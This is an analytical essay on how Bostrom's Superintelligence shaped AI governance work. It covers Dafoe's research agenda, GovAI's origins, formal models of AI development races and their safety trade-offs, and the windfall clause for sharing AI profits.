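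The second part of the common good principle, about "widely shared ethical ideals", corresponds to what the authors call epsilon-magnanimity. Epsilon is the usual mathematical symbol for a very small positive quantity. The idea is that a tiny fraction of a vast fortune should be spent on satisfying a value if that is all it takes and nobody objects to the value except because of its cost.

For example, a poor state that gives 0.1 per cent of its output in foreign aid achieves little more than one that gives nothing. If a state became so rich that 0.1 per cent would give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving that much instead of nothing would make an enormous difference, and raising it to 10 per cent might matter much less. The authors conclude that policy should aim above all to keep generosity from falling to zero, rather than to maximise its average level.

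Another example is a planner who cares mostly about shoppers but slightly about animals. The planner permits factory farming in a poor economy because it makes meat cheap, but even this slight concern is enough to end it in a sufficiently rich one.

Epsilon-magnanimity answers part of Patrick Lin's objection to Asilomar principle 23. Even an uncommon value qualifies if it has a little support and no direct opposition, so that money is the only obstacle. But this does not help when people directly oppose one another's values, and Lin had most reason to worry about those disputes.

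The authors also consider power, which principle 23 leaves out. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives. Behind the veil of ignorance, which Joshua Greene also invoked, nearly everyone should therefore want both power and wealth to stay fairly widely spread.

Bostrom and colleagues cite the book for the existential risk from AI, the possible mistreatment of conscious software, and an estimate of how many digital minds could eventually exist. They do not cite it for universal benefit or epsilon-magnanimity, the ideas that most clearly continue its common good principle, so someone tracing that principle through citations alone would miss them. Because Bostrom is an author of both works, the connection is easy to accept but does not count as uptake by others.

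### Dafoe's agenda

The last of the four documents, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), covers much more than the others. It divides the field into three parts, which Dafoe compares to aspects of building a city. The "technical landscape" is like the price and strength of steel, "AI politics" is like the conflicts among developers, residents and businesses, and "ideal governance" is like the master plan. Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017.

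Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, and competition that gradually forces everyone to give up what they care about. Of these four, he cites *Superintelligence* only for the third. Elsewhere he cites it on how fast AI might improve, the advantage the first superintelligence might confer, and the difficulty of controlling it. All these citations concern the book's account of the technology and its dangers.

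Dafoe also recommends the book as a "rich overview" of the field and picks out four chapters, including "The strategic picture", in which Bostrom made his proposals. This is a stronger endorsement than a passing citation, but it does not show which proposals Dafoe accepted, and his treatment of each one gives a better idea of that.

Dafoe's agenda has a section on the race dynamic and another on ways of avoiding or ending a race. Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others, and he adds that developers might give up openness and democratic control, not just safety, to win. At the EA Global conference in Boston in 2017, he had described a conjecture that developers can make an AI system safe fairly easily if they have time to test the finished version, much as drug companies test medicines, but have almost no hope of doing so without that time. If so, preventing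 a race may matter as much as solving the technical problem.

Dafoe cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of races but does not treat its conclusions as settled. He writes that a race is plausibly more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, and he wants researchers to find out whether this holds generally. He points to a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. The answer affects policy because, if close races are more dangerous, leading developers should arguably keep their results from spreading. Dafoe refers readers to Bostrom's paper on openness for the options.

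The common good principle appears mainly through later documents. In his section on values, Dafoe lists the desiderata of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, including universal benefit and magnanimity. He then suggests that two broader principles, security and autonomy, are in tension. In a footnote, he recommends the Asilomar Principles as a statement of "some broadly appealing principles", alongside the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal for a global AI charter. He also writes that an international AI coalition would ideally have a constitutional commitment to "a common good", but does not attribute the phrase to Bostrom.

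In the agenda, Dafoe also gives the reasoning behind the windfall clause, suggesting that it may be possible to commit today to sharing future wealth. He cites the 2016 paper for this, not the book, so an idea from 2014 reached the agenda through a later work with the same author.

In the agenda, Dafoe asks two questions that anyone applying differential technological development would have to answer: which capabilities will help defenders more than attackers, and how likely it is that AI that gives wise advice will arrive before AI that could deliver a crippling cyberattack. He is asking for forecasts, whereas Bostrom wanted people to change the order of arrival. The word "differential" does not appear in the agenda. The nearest match is "differentially", in a sentence about job losses affecting some countries more than others.

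Dafoe goes beyond forecasting only when he considers how institutions might prevent new extreme risks. He asks which AI capabilities could help, how probable they are, and "what could be done to increase their probability". This applies the half of Bostrom's principle that favors speeding up protective technologies to different kinds of AI, as Miles Brundage had recommended in 2015. Dafoe thanks Brundage for comments, but the agenda does not show where he got the idea. He says little about slowing dangerous technologies, apart from restricting the spread of research.

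### Older sources

Much of the agenda can be understood without knowing Bostrom's work. Dafoe had studied the causes of war, and his material on ending races comes largely from arms control. He wants researchers to learn from the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under an international authority. He also lists the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a success worth studying.

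Dafoe sets out four kinds of international body, from weakest to strongest. The first would only set safety standards, which he considers feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous technology directly. It is close to Bostrom's joint international project, but Dafoe names a different model, the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 to control nuclear materials.

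He told Wiblin and Harris that in 1946 the world "almost had strong global governance of a powerful technology", and he largely blamed Stalin for the failure. He did not think this proved that binding control was impossible, but he saw a serious difficulty in applying the plan to AI. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report identified steps in producing nuclear material that no country would need unless it was thinking about a bomb, and inspectors could focus on those steps. But a capable AI system built for one task can often be easily adapted to a dangerous one.

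The agenda also lists six conditions that make an agreement more likely: both sides see great gains from it, they otherwise trust each other, they agree on what counts as compliance, they can verify it quickly, neither would lose much if the other cheated, and neither would gain much by cheating. Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other technologies on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first two, because rivals might recognise an existential risk and because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. Bostrom's norm avoids some of these difficulties by starting without a formal agreement. Dafoe agreed that cooperation often begins with norms, but warned that unwritten ones tend to be crude and often inadequate.

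His section on international political economy, the study of how states and markets affect each other, is even further from the book. A few firms may capture most of the profits from AI, and countries without such firms may subsidise national champions or shut out foreign ones. Governments might also compete to tax AI companies as little as possible. These races require no superintelligence. Dafoe said in the interview that mass unemployment, entrenched monopolies, ubiquitous surveillance and less secure nuclear forces could result from the AI of 2017 if people just collected more data and built more sensors and computers.

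Dafoe took much of the agenda's account of what could go wrong with superhuman AI from Bostrom's book, which he cites. He relied at least as much on his own discipline when writing about the politics of preventing those outcomes.

### How GovAI began

Dafoe came to Bostrom's institute, FHI, from the study of great-power politics. He had been interested in AI since reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as an undergraduate, but for years he reassured friends that there was still time, because computers could not beat people at the board game Go. He planned to start working on AI once he had tenure. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he decided that he could not wait, contacted Bostrom and began collaborating with FHI.

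In 2017 he was an assistant professor at Yale and was helping to build FHI's AI Politics and Policy Group. By May 2018 the group had almost a dozen people and was called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI (2018) wrote in its annual report that it took the new name partly to signal its growth. That year it had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and it produced more than ten research outputs.

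When Wiblin asked whether AlphaGo or *Superintelligence* had caused the growing interest in AI strategy, Dafoe credited both. He said that the book "had a huge impact on the world's awareness of the dangers of advanced AI", but this does not mention its strategic proposals. He also said it was AlphaGo that changed his own plans. The book may have made Bostrom the obvious person to contact, although FHI was already nine years old when the book came out, and Dafoe could have found the institute anyway.

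### Colleagues citing colleagues

Critics have argued that the field's ideas circulate within a small community that also funds and recruits its members. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, which builds up its membership and its body of knowledge together. They examine four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Members bring the community's ideas to their jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations.

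The early agendas fit this description well. Dafoe addresses his to people who already prioritise extreme risks, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation from the same movement, and Dafoe advised interested listeners to email Carrick Flynn, his co-author, or apply to FHI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thank 37 people by name in their paper, and 13 of them, including FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are also among the 39 whom Dafoe thanks in his agenda.

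GovAI and Bostrom shared some funders. GovAI reported receiving $276,000 from FLI, which had also funded Bostrom in 2015. Open Philanthropy had recently awarded FHI as a whole £13.3 million. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, and cites him on how transformative AI could be.

How often these documents cite Bostrom, or one another, is therefore a poor measure of his influence outside the community. The same few people account for much of the apparent agreement among several organisations. FLI funds Bostrom, Bostrom writes with Dafoe, and Dafoe cites their paper beside FLI's principles.

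The criticism has less force against the claim that the proposals were taken up at all. Every research field begins with people who know one another, and Dafoe was an established scholar from another discipline when he joined. He also used the book selectively. He omitted differential technological development and questioned whether close races are the most dangerous, which he would probably not have done if he had simply been repeating the views of his institute's director. The community also had outside support from the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust, and Dafoe thanks political scientists such as Duncan Snidal and Kenneth Schultz.

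Citations also don't capture every idea that spread beyond the community. GovAI mentions that in 2018 Bostrom took part in an "AGI Weekend" held by Sam Altman of OpenAI, an event for DeepMind's ethics fellows, and a summit convened by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He could have discussed any of his proposals there with people who would never cite him. His attendance shows only that he had the opportunity, so evidence of influence has to come from what laboratories and governments later wrote and did.

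## Formal models of an AI race

Bostrom's account of races draws on a mathematical model, which other researchers could use without accepting the rest of the book. The model appeared a year before the book in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), which describes a race in which each team can get ahead by neglecting safety. FHI issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Shulman worked on it as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. The model therefore came from the same small group of researchers as the early research agendas, but economists, political scientists and evolutionary game theorists have since revised it.

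### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect the danger, because only the winner finishes an AI.

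A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely. If *μ* is large, teams usually differ so much in capability that they gain little by skimping on safety. If *μ* is small, the outcome of the race depends largely on how willing each team is to take risks.

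Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. With no information, teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. With private information, each team knows only its own, and with public information, every team knows everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information condition was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI.

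### The lead divided by enmity

The leader's choice is easiest to derive when capabilities are public. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore overtakes if

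*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Its safety level is the lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, which is the formula in the paper.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. The second team could win by dropping just below 0.2, but it already expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing, so it has no reason to. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The probability of disaster changes as follows with other leads and enmities:

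| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. The leader always wins but still takes risks because of the team behind it. If the two teams are equal, the formula gives a safety level of 0, so disaster is certain even if they dislike each other only slightly. This result is hard to believe, and it follows from the assumption that even the smallest advantage decides the race.

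### Teams, enmity and information

Lower enmity does not raise the risk in any of the three conditions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. They sum this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs", which is also Bostrom's case for collaboration in brief.

The number of teams has a less consistent effect. With no information, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), so adding teams makes each of them less careful. Adding teams also increases the risk of disaster with public information. If enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 to 67 per cent. With private information, a team of capability *c* chooses *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), so weak teams take the most risks. Extra teams make everyone less careful, but they also make it less likely that a weak team will win. If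 enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, the formulas give a risk of 56 per cent for two teams and 72 per cent for five. If *μ* is 4, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only when the risk is already about 5 per cent or less.

The best-known result is that more information can increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the risk is zero with no information, 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information. The paper calls this an "information hazard", Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowledge. Private information is dangerous only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. Public information is dangerous whenever the second team is close behind. Both situations become less likely as *μ* grows, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster, so public information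 is more dangerous than private information when *μ* is large.

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger rises the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but their results are more mixed. The risk is always lowest when teams have no information, but it can be lower with public information than with private. If enmity and *μ* are both 0.5, for example, the risk for two teams is 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public information. They therefore suggest more sharing in some races and more secrecy in others, and note that secrecy can hinder trust.

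The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. Miles Brundage had made a similar point about the book. If they are right, no team would reduce its safety level to zero. But even if every AI needed a safety level of 0.3 to be useful, a winner at that level would still cause a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

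### Adding luck

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a state that is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10, and 99 per cent if it is 50. When *m* is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so it has little reason to do so. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the lead divided by enmity, so the 2013 formula is the extreme case.

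More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether information is harmful. In one example with high enmity, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (*m*) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. The warning about information therefore holds mainly for bitter rivals in a race where small advantages matter a lot. Bostrom's broader claim that rivalry reduces safety holds whenever cutting corners gives a state a useful advantage.

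In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser can also cause a disaster, since states may run risky tests before anyone wins. The outcome is worse than in the 2013 model because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind and rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest disclosure might have prevented this buildup, because the Americans would have been less afraid if they had known the Soviet Union was behind. But they chose the case as an illustration, so it does not test the model. The model is also about taking fewer precautions,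 whereas the Americans responded by building more missiles.

### When safety improvements fail to reduce risk

In his research agenda, Dafoe asked whether close races are generally the most dangerous. He later worked on the question with two political scientists in a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022). The paper replaces the single choice of a safety level with a series of decisions about deployment. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state's knowledge advances by chance, so one that is behind may catch up.

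Making the technology safer can increase the risk in this model. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, each use of a state's most powerful version has more than a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Both states hold back while one is ahead, and if the other catches up, they use the weaker version. If researchers reduce that chance to just under 17 per cent, both states always deploy their most powerful version, and the overall risk of disaster rises. Further improvements lower the risk, because the states are no longer holding back. This is risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. It is a problem for any plan to speed up protective work, including Bostrom's.

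A reader of *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint" by developers, and he doubted that there was any at the time. If everyone is already going as fast as possible, safety work makes them safer. The model gives the same result for states that always deploy their most powerful version, so the disagreement is about whether developers are holding back. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of this research, points out that competition often makes risk compensation worse, but that safety research can also reduce risk in several ways.

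Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a reasonable chance of winning with cruder technology, it may gamble on deploying that technology before understanding it. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. But if it is too far behind to have much chance, or enmity is only moderate, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. The 2013 rule that a larger lead makes everyone safer therefore does not always hold, but the advice to reduce enmity still does, because higher enmity never lowers the risk in this model either.

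*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) comes closest to a formal version of Bostrom's proposal for collaboration. It considers a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both states can have enough reason to keep the pact without an outside enforcer. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the leader has an incentive to share if the two are not too close in capability. This bargain requires a known leader, whereas Bostrom wanted commitments made before anyone knew who would lead.

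### Companies that copy success

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team calculates its best choice. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and their colleagues instead use evolutionary game theory, in which companies imitate whichever strategies are doing well. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies race through many rounds to dominate a market. In each round, a SAFE company pays for precautions, while an UNSAFE company skips them and advances faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its own gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a version of the model in which customers may also discover that a company has been unsafe and refuse its products.

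*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) describes three regions in the results. In one, safety is best for society and companies adopt it without regulation. In another, faster and less cautious innovation is best for society, and companies adopt that. The model supports regulation only in the region between them, where companies act unsafely but society would prefer safety. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that punishing all unsafe companies would also suppress useful innovation. Punishing only companies that break a voluntary commitment avoids most of this harm and still makes the middle region much safer.

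Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds in one of the model's three regions. The model also leaves out his greatest worry, a superintelligence that nobody could control, which would harm the careful companies too. In the model, a disaster harms only the careless company, so haste can sometimes be good for everyone else. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes the risks of a race in a particular AI market as falling more on individual developers and users than on society as a whole, which may well be true of many products.

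### Models from 2025 and 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. In the behaviour they study, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. A leader may therefore choose to pause even without a treaty.

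*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. It also finds that firms have more difficulty keeping to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden. Secrecy looked helpful in the 2013 model because each team made a single choice and could not respond to the others. It looks worse when restraint depends on seeing whether a rival is restrained too. The paper also reports a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing the industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which supports Bostrom's concern about the number of teams.

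*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a simpler race between two identical players, in which safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate that neither can change. The paper acknowledges both limitations, which mean the model cannot show what a desperate laggard would do or whether a player would choose to spend more on safety.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people behave in a race. Anonymous pairs of participants play rival companies and choose safe or unsafe development in each round. In a version with language models as players, whose rules are given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), safe development advances a company by one step and unsafe development by one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The more often a company has chosen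 unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything it has earned. The human participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, as Stafford and colleagues would expect of a competitor who is behind but could still win. But they risked only their own winnings, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would act if a mistake could kill everyone.

### A research programme

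These papers are good evidence that other researchers took up the idea of a race in which safety suffers. In 2020, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* could cite only a few formal studies. In 2023, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* described a "growing body of literature" that followed Armstrong and colleagues. By 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* described underinvestment in safety because of competition as a familiar mechanism. An earlier version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues was titled *Information Hazards in AI Races*, borrowing Bostrom's term "information hazard".

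The book's contribution to this is less clear. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites the book and the model together for the claim that unsafe races make AI catastrophes more likely. Most of the formal papers build on the model, and could have done so without the book. Economists had already been modelling technological races, in the form of patent races, since at least 1979. Bostrom and his colleagues added enmity between rivals, a disaster that harms every team, and a trade-off between safety and speed.

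The papers cannot show that real developers behave this way. Each model shows what teams would do under certain incentives, and the results change considerably when those incentives change. An AI company might care about its reputation, misjudge its rivals, or include people who refuse to take the risk. Researchers have to study the companies themselves to find out whether they cut back on safety when a rival gets close.

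### Does talk of a race encourage one?

In the 2013 model, no team can stay out of the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same simplification, but point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme and suggest a model in which a state can decline to compete. Treating AI as a race could also affect how people behave outside the models. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative, and warn that the narrative can itself encourage a race. They accept that the narrative partly reflects real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the 2013 model, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked him for helpful discussions.

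Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that a government has more reason to cut corners when it believes a small advantage will decide the race, even if that belief is false. They accordingly warn against giving in to unfounded hype about rapid progress. An adviser could therefore make a race more dangerous just by exaggerating how close and decisive it is.

A common reply is that staying silent about an AI race would not help either. This came up at a workshop in Tokyo in October 2017, which GoodAI, an AI research company, organised with the AI Roadmap Institute. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh both took part, a month before they finished their paper. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership write in their account of the workshop that if a race is under way, "we won't achieve anything by not discussing it". They argue that public discussion builds trust and includes people from more disciplines, though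 they also want to avoid fearmongering.

The workshop followed an earlier one called "Avoiding the Precipice" and helped GoodAI prepare a public contest for ideas on "AI Race Avoidance". The participants' two main worries, both of which Bostrom had raised, were that developers would neglect safety and that only a few people would benefit. They thought that companies were then competing over narrow AI and that a winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years. They wanted it to be "okay to come second", which amounts to lowering enmity. Some thought competition could also be a useful stimulus, so the organisers planned to rename the contest and speak of guiding or managing the race instead of avoiding it.

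The reply justifies discussing a race that already exists, but not calling everything a race. Bova, Müller and Harack, who model firms joining a windfall clause in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), cite Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern and compromise by mostly writing "competition" and keeping "race" for discussion of the 2013 model. Others have kept "race", including Perry World House and RAND, whose *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats a race between leading powers, particularly the United States and China, as real and likely to intensify.

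Some writers use the assumptions behind the race to argue against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start with two beliefs that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these beliefs also imply a greater risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which cites the published version of the 2013 model, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning applies less to arguments like these, which give a government that already believes in the race a reason to leave it.

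## The windfall clause and other plans for sharing the gains

The windfall clause, under which a firm would give away its profits above a very high ceiling, is the easiest proposal to trace to Bostrom's book. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a GovAI report, develops the idea most fully and cites Bostrom's passage on the common good.

Cullen O'Keefe, the report's lead author, took the windfall clause from Bostrom's book. The name alone wouldn't show this, because American local governments that subsidise sports arenas sometimes put a "windfall clause" in the contract, which gives the public a share if the owner sells the team for a very high price. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that people at FHI had liked the idea but hadn't pursued it, because company directors owe a duty to shareholders and it was uncertain whether they could lawfully promise profits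 to outsiders. In the summer of 2018 FHI asked him to research the law, and he concluded that it was not "a particularly hard case".

### Brackets instead of a ceiling

Under the clause, a firm would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. O'Keefe and colleagues set the threshold for a windfall at about 1 per cent of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Bostrom had suggested a fixed sum, which might seem small after decades of fast growth.

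"The Windfall Clause" illustrates the payments with rates that work like income tax brackets. In its example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
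| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The firm pays just under 10 per cent of its $5 trillion profit. Under a trillion-dollar ceiling like Bostrom's, it would pay $4 trillion, about eight times as much. The promise is much less generous because O'Keefe and colleagues want a firm always to keep part of any extra profit. Otherwise it would have no reason to earn more and might deliberately keep its profits low.

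The 1 per cent rate in the second bracket raises little money. It is meant to get a firm used to paying and to make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never intended to be bound. Few firms would owe even that. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 per cent of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket. *The Windfall Clause* found no firm in history that had reached the third.

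The firm pays a separate body, the distributor, which decides how to spend the money, whereas Bostrom had suggested dividing it evenly. *The Windfall Clause* questions whether equal cash payments would be enough on their own, since health programmes such as malaria prevention seem to do more good per dollar. It also calls for people everywhere to have some say, perhaps by letting them elect some of the distributor's decision-makers.

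### Whether directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware law because more large American corporations are registered there than in any other state. Delaware courts rarely second-guess a business decision, but they require corporate gifts to be reasonable. To judge what is reasonable, they use federal tax law as a guide, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of its taxable income. A firm well into the clause's third bracket would have to give more than that.

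*The Windfall Clause* answers that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. It compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, the year investors valued the whole company at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. In hindsight this was far too much pay for a company of that size, but it was probably appropriate when nobody knew what the options would be worth.

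To estimate the cost of signing, they suppose that a firm has a 1 per cent chance of owing the $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year, they put the promise's 2019 value at about $649 million. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. A large technology company could afford either sum, and might recover some of it through customers' goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation.

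This argument works only while a windfall is unlikely. The paper acknowledges that signing might breach the directors' duty if windfall profits were imminent. Company law therefore gives another reason, besides Bostrom's, to commit early, since the directors of a company clearly in the lead may no longer be free to sign.

A shareholder might also sue years later, when the payments fell due. "The Windfall Clause" expects a Delaware court to refuse to block them, because doing so would harm innocent recipients. It acknowledges that courts can depart from precedent, especially when a contract is so novel, and that there is little precedent on the size of gifts. The one Delaware case it cites on size concerned a settlement that included donations to a museum. The parties disagreed about whether the gift came to 7 per cent of the company's net income or more than 15, and the court approved the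 settlement without deciding which figure was right.

### Evasion, investment and power

O'Keefe and colleagues write that they are "not very confident" that firms ought to adopt the clause. They think a careful contract could stop a firm from hiding profits in subsidiaries by counting the profits of the whole group. They are less sure what would restrain a firm that had become one of the world's most powerful organisations and could bribe or threaten judges. They suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. Like Asilomar principle 23, the clause shares money without sharing control of the AI.

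*The Windfall Clause* describes a signature as a "costly signal" of good intentions, but it also predicts that the firms most willing to sign will be those least likely to earn a windfall. If signing costs those firms almost nothing, it is weak evidence of their intentions.

Investors might prefer firms that had not signed, which would put the more public-spirited ones at a disadvantage. *The Windfall Clause* suggests that firms could pay in shares instead of cash. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a former equity analyst who writes as Larks replied that this makes little difference, since a company can sell new shares to raise cash or spend cash to buy shares back. Exempting shares issued after the signing would help attract new investors, but a start-up could then issue so many that the clause covered only about 1 per cent of the company. O'Keefe mentioned another design, in which the firm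 would issue a special class of low-ranking shares when it signed and place them in trust.

Larks also calculated that an investment returning 20 per cent would return only 5 per cent after a 25 per cent tax and a 50 per cent windfall payment, which is too little to justify a moderately risky project. The 50 per cent rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. In the bracket below, where the rate is 20 per cent, the return would be 11 per cent, so the objection is weaker but still partly holds. O’Keefe agreed that the clause would discourage some innovation and that his report had not dealt adequately with the economic literature, but he thought the benefits probably outweighed the lost innovation.

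### When firms gain by joining

The 2020 report recommends the clause mainly as a way to share wealth fairly. Bova and colleagues found that it could also make a race safer. They added it to the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Here the teams are firms, and each pledges a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. A further quantity, *d*, measures how much firms dislike giving the money away. It is 0 if they value the donation as much as keeping the money, and 1 if they consider it as bad as a disaster. With the clause in force, firms behave as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

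*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

When the winner keeps less of the prize, losing matters less, so firms have less reason to cut corners on safety. If they pledge the whole prize, enmity disappears and the leader takes every precaution.

In the earlier example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a 60 per cent probability of disaster. If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls to about 0.28 and the probability of disaster falls to 28 per cent. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it has promised half the prize to others, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. The second firm's payoff more than doubles.

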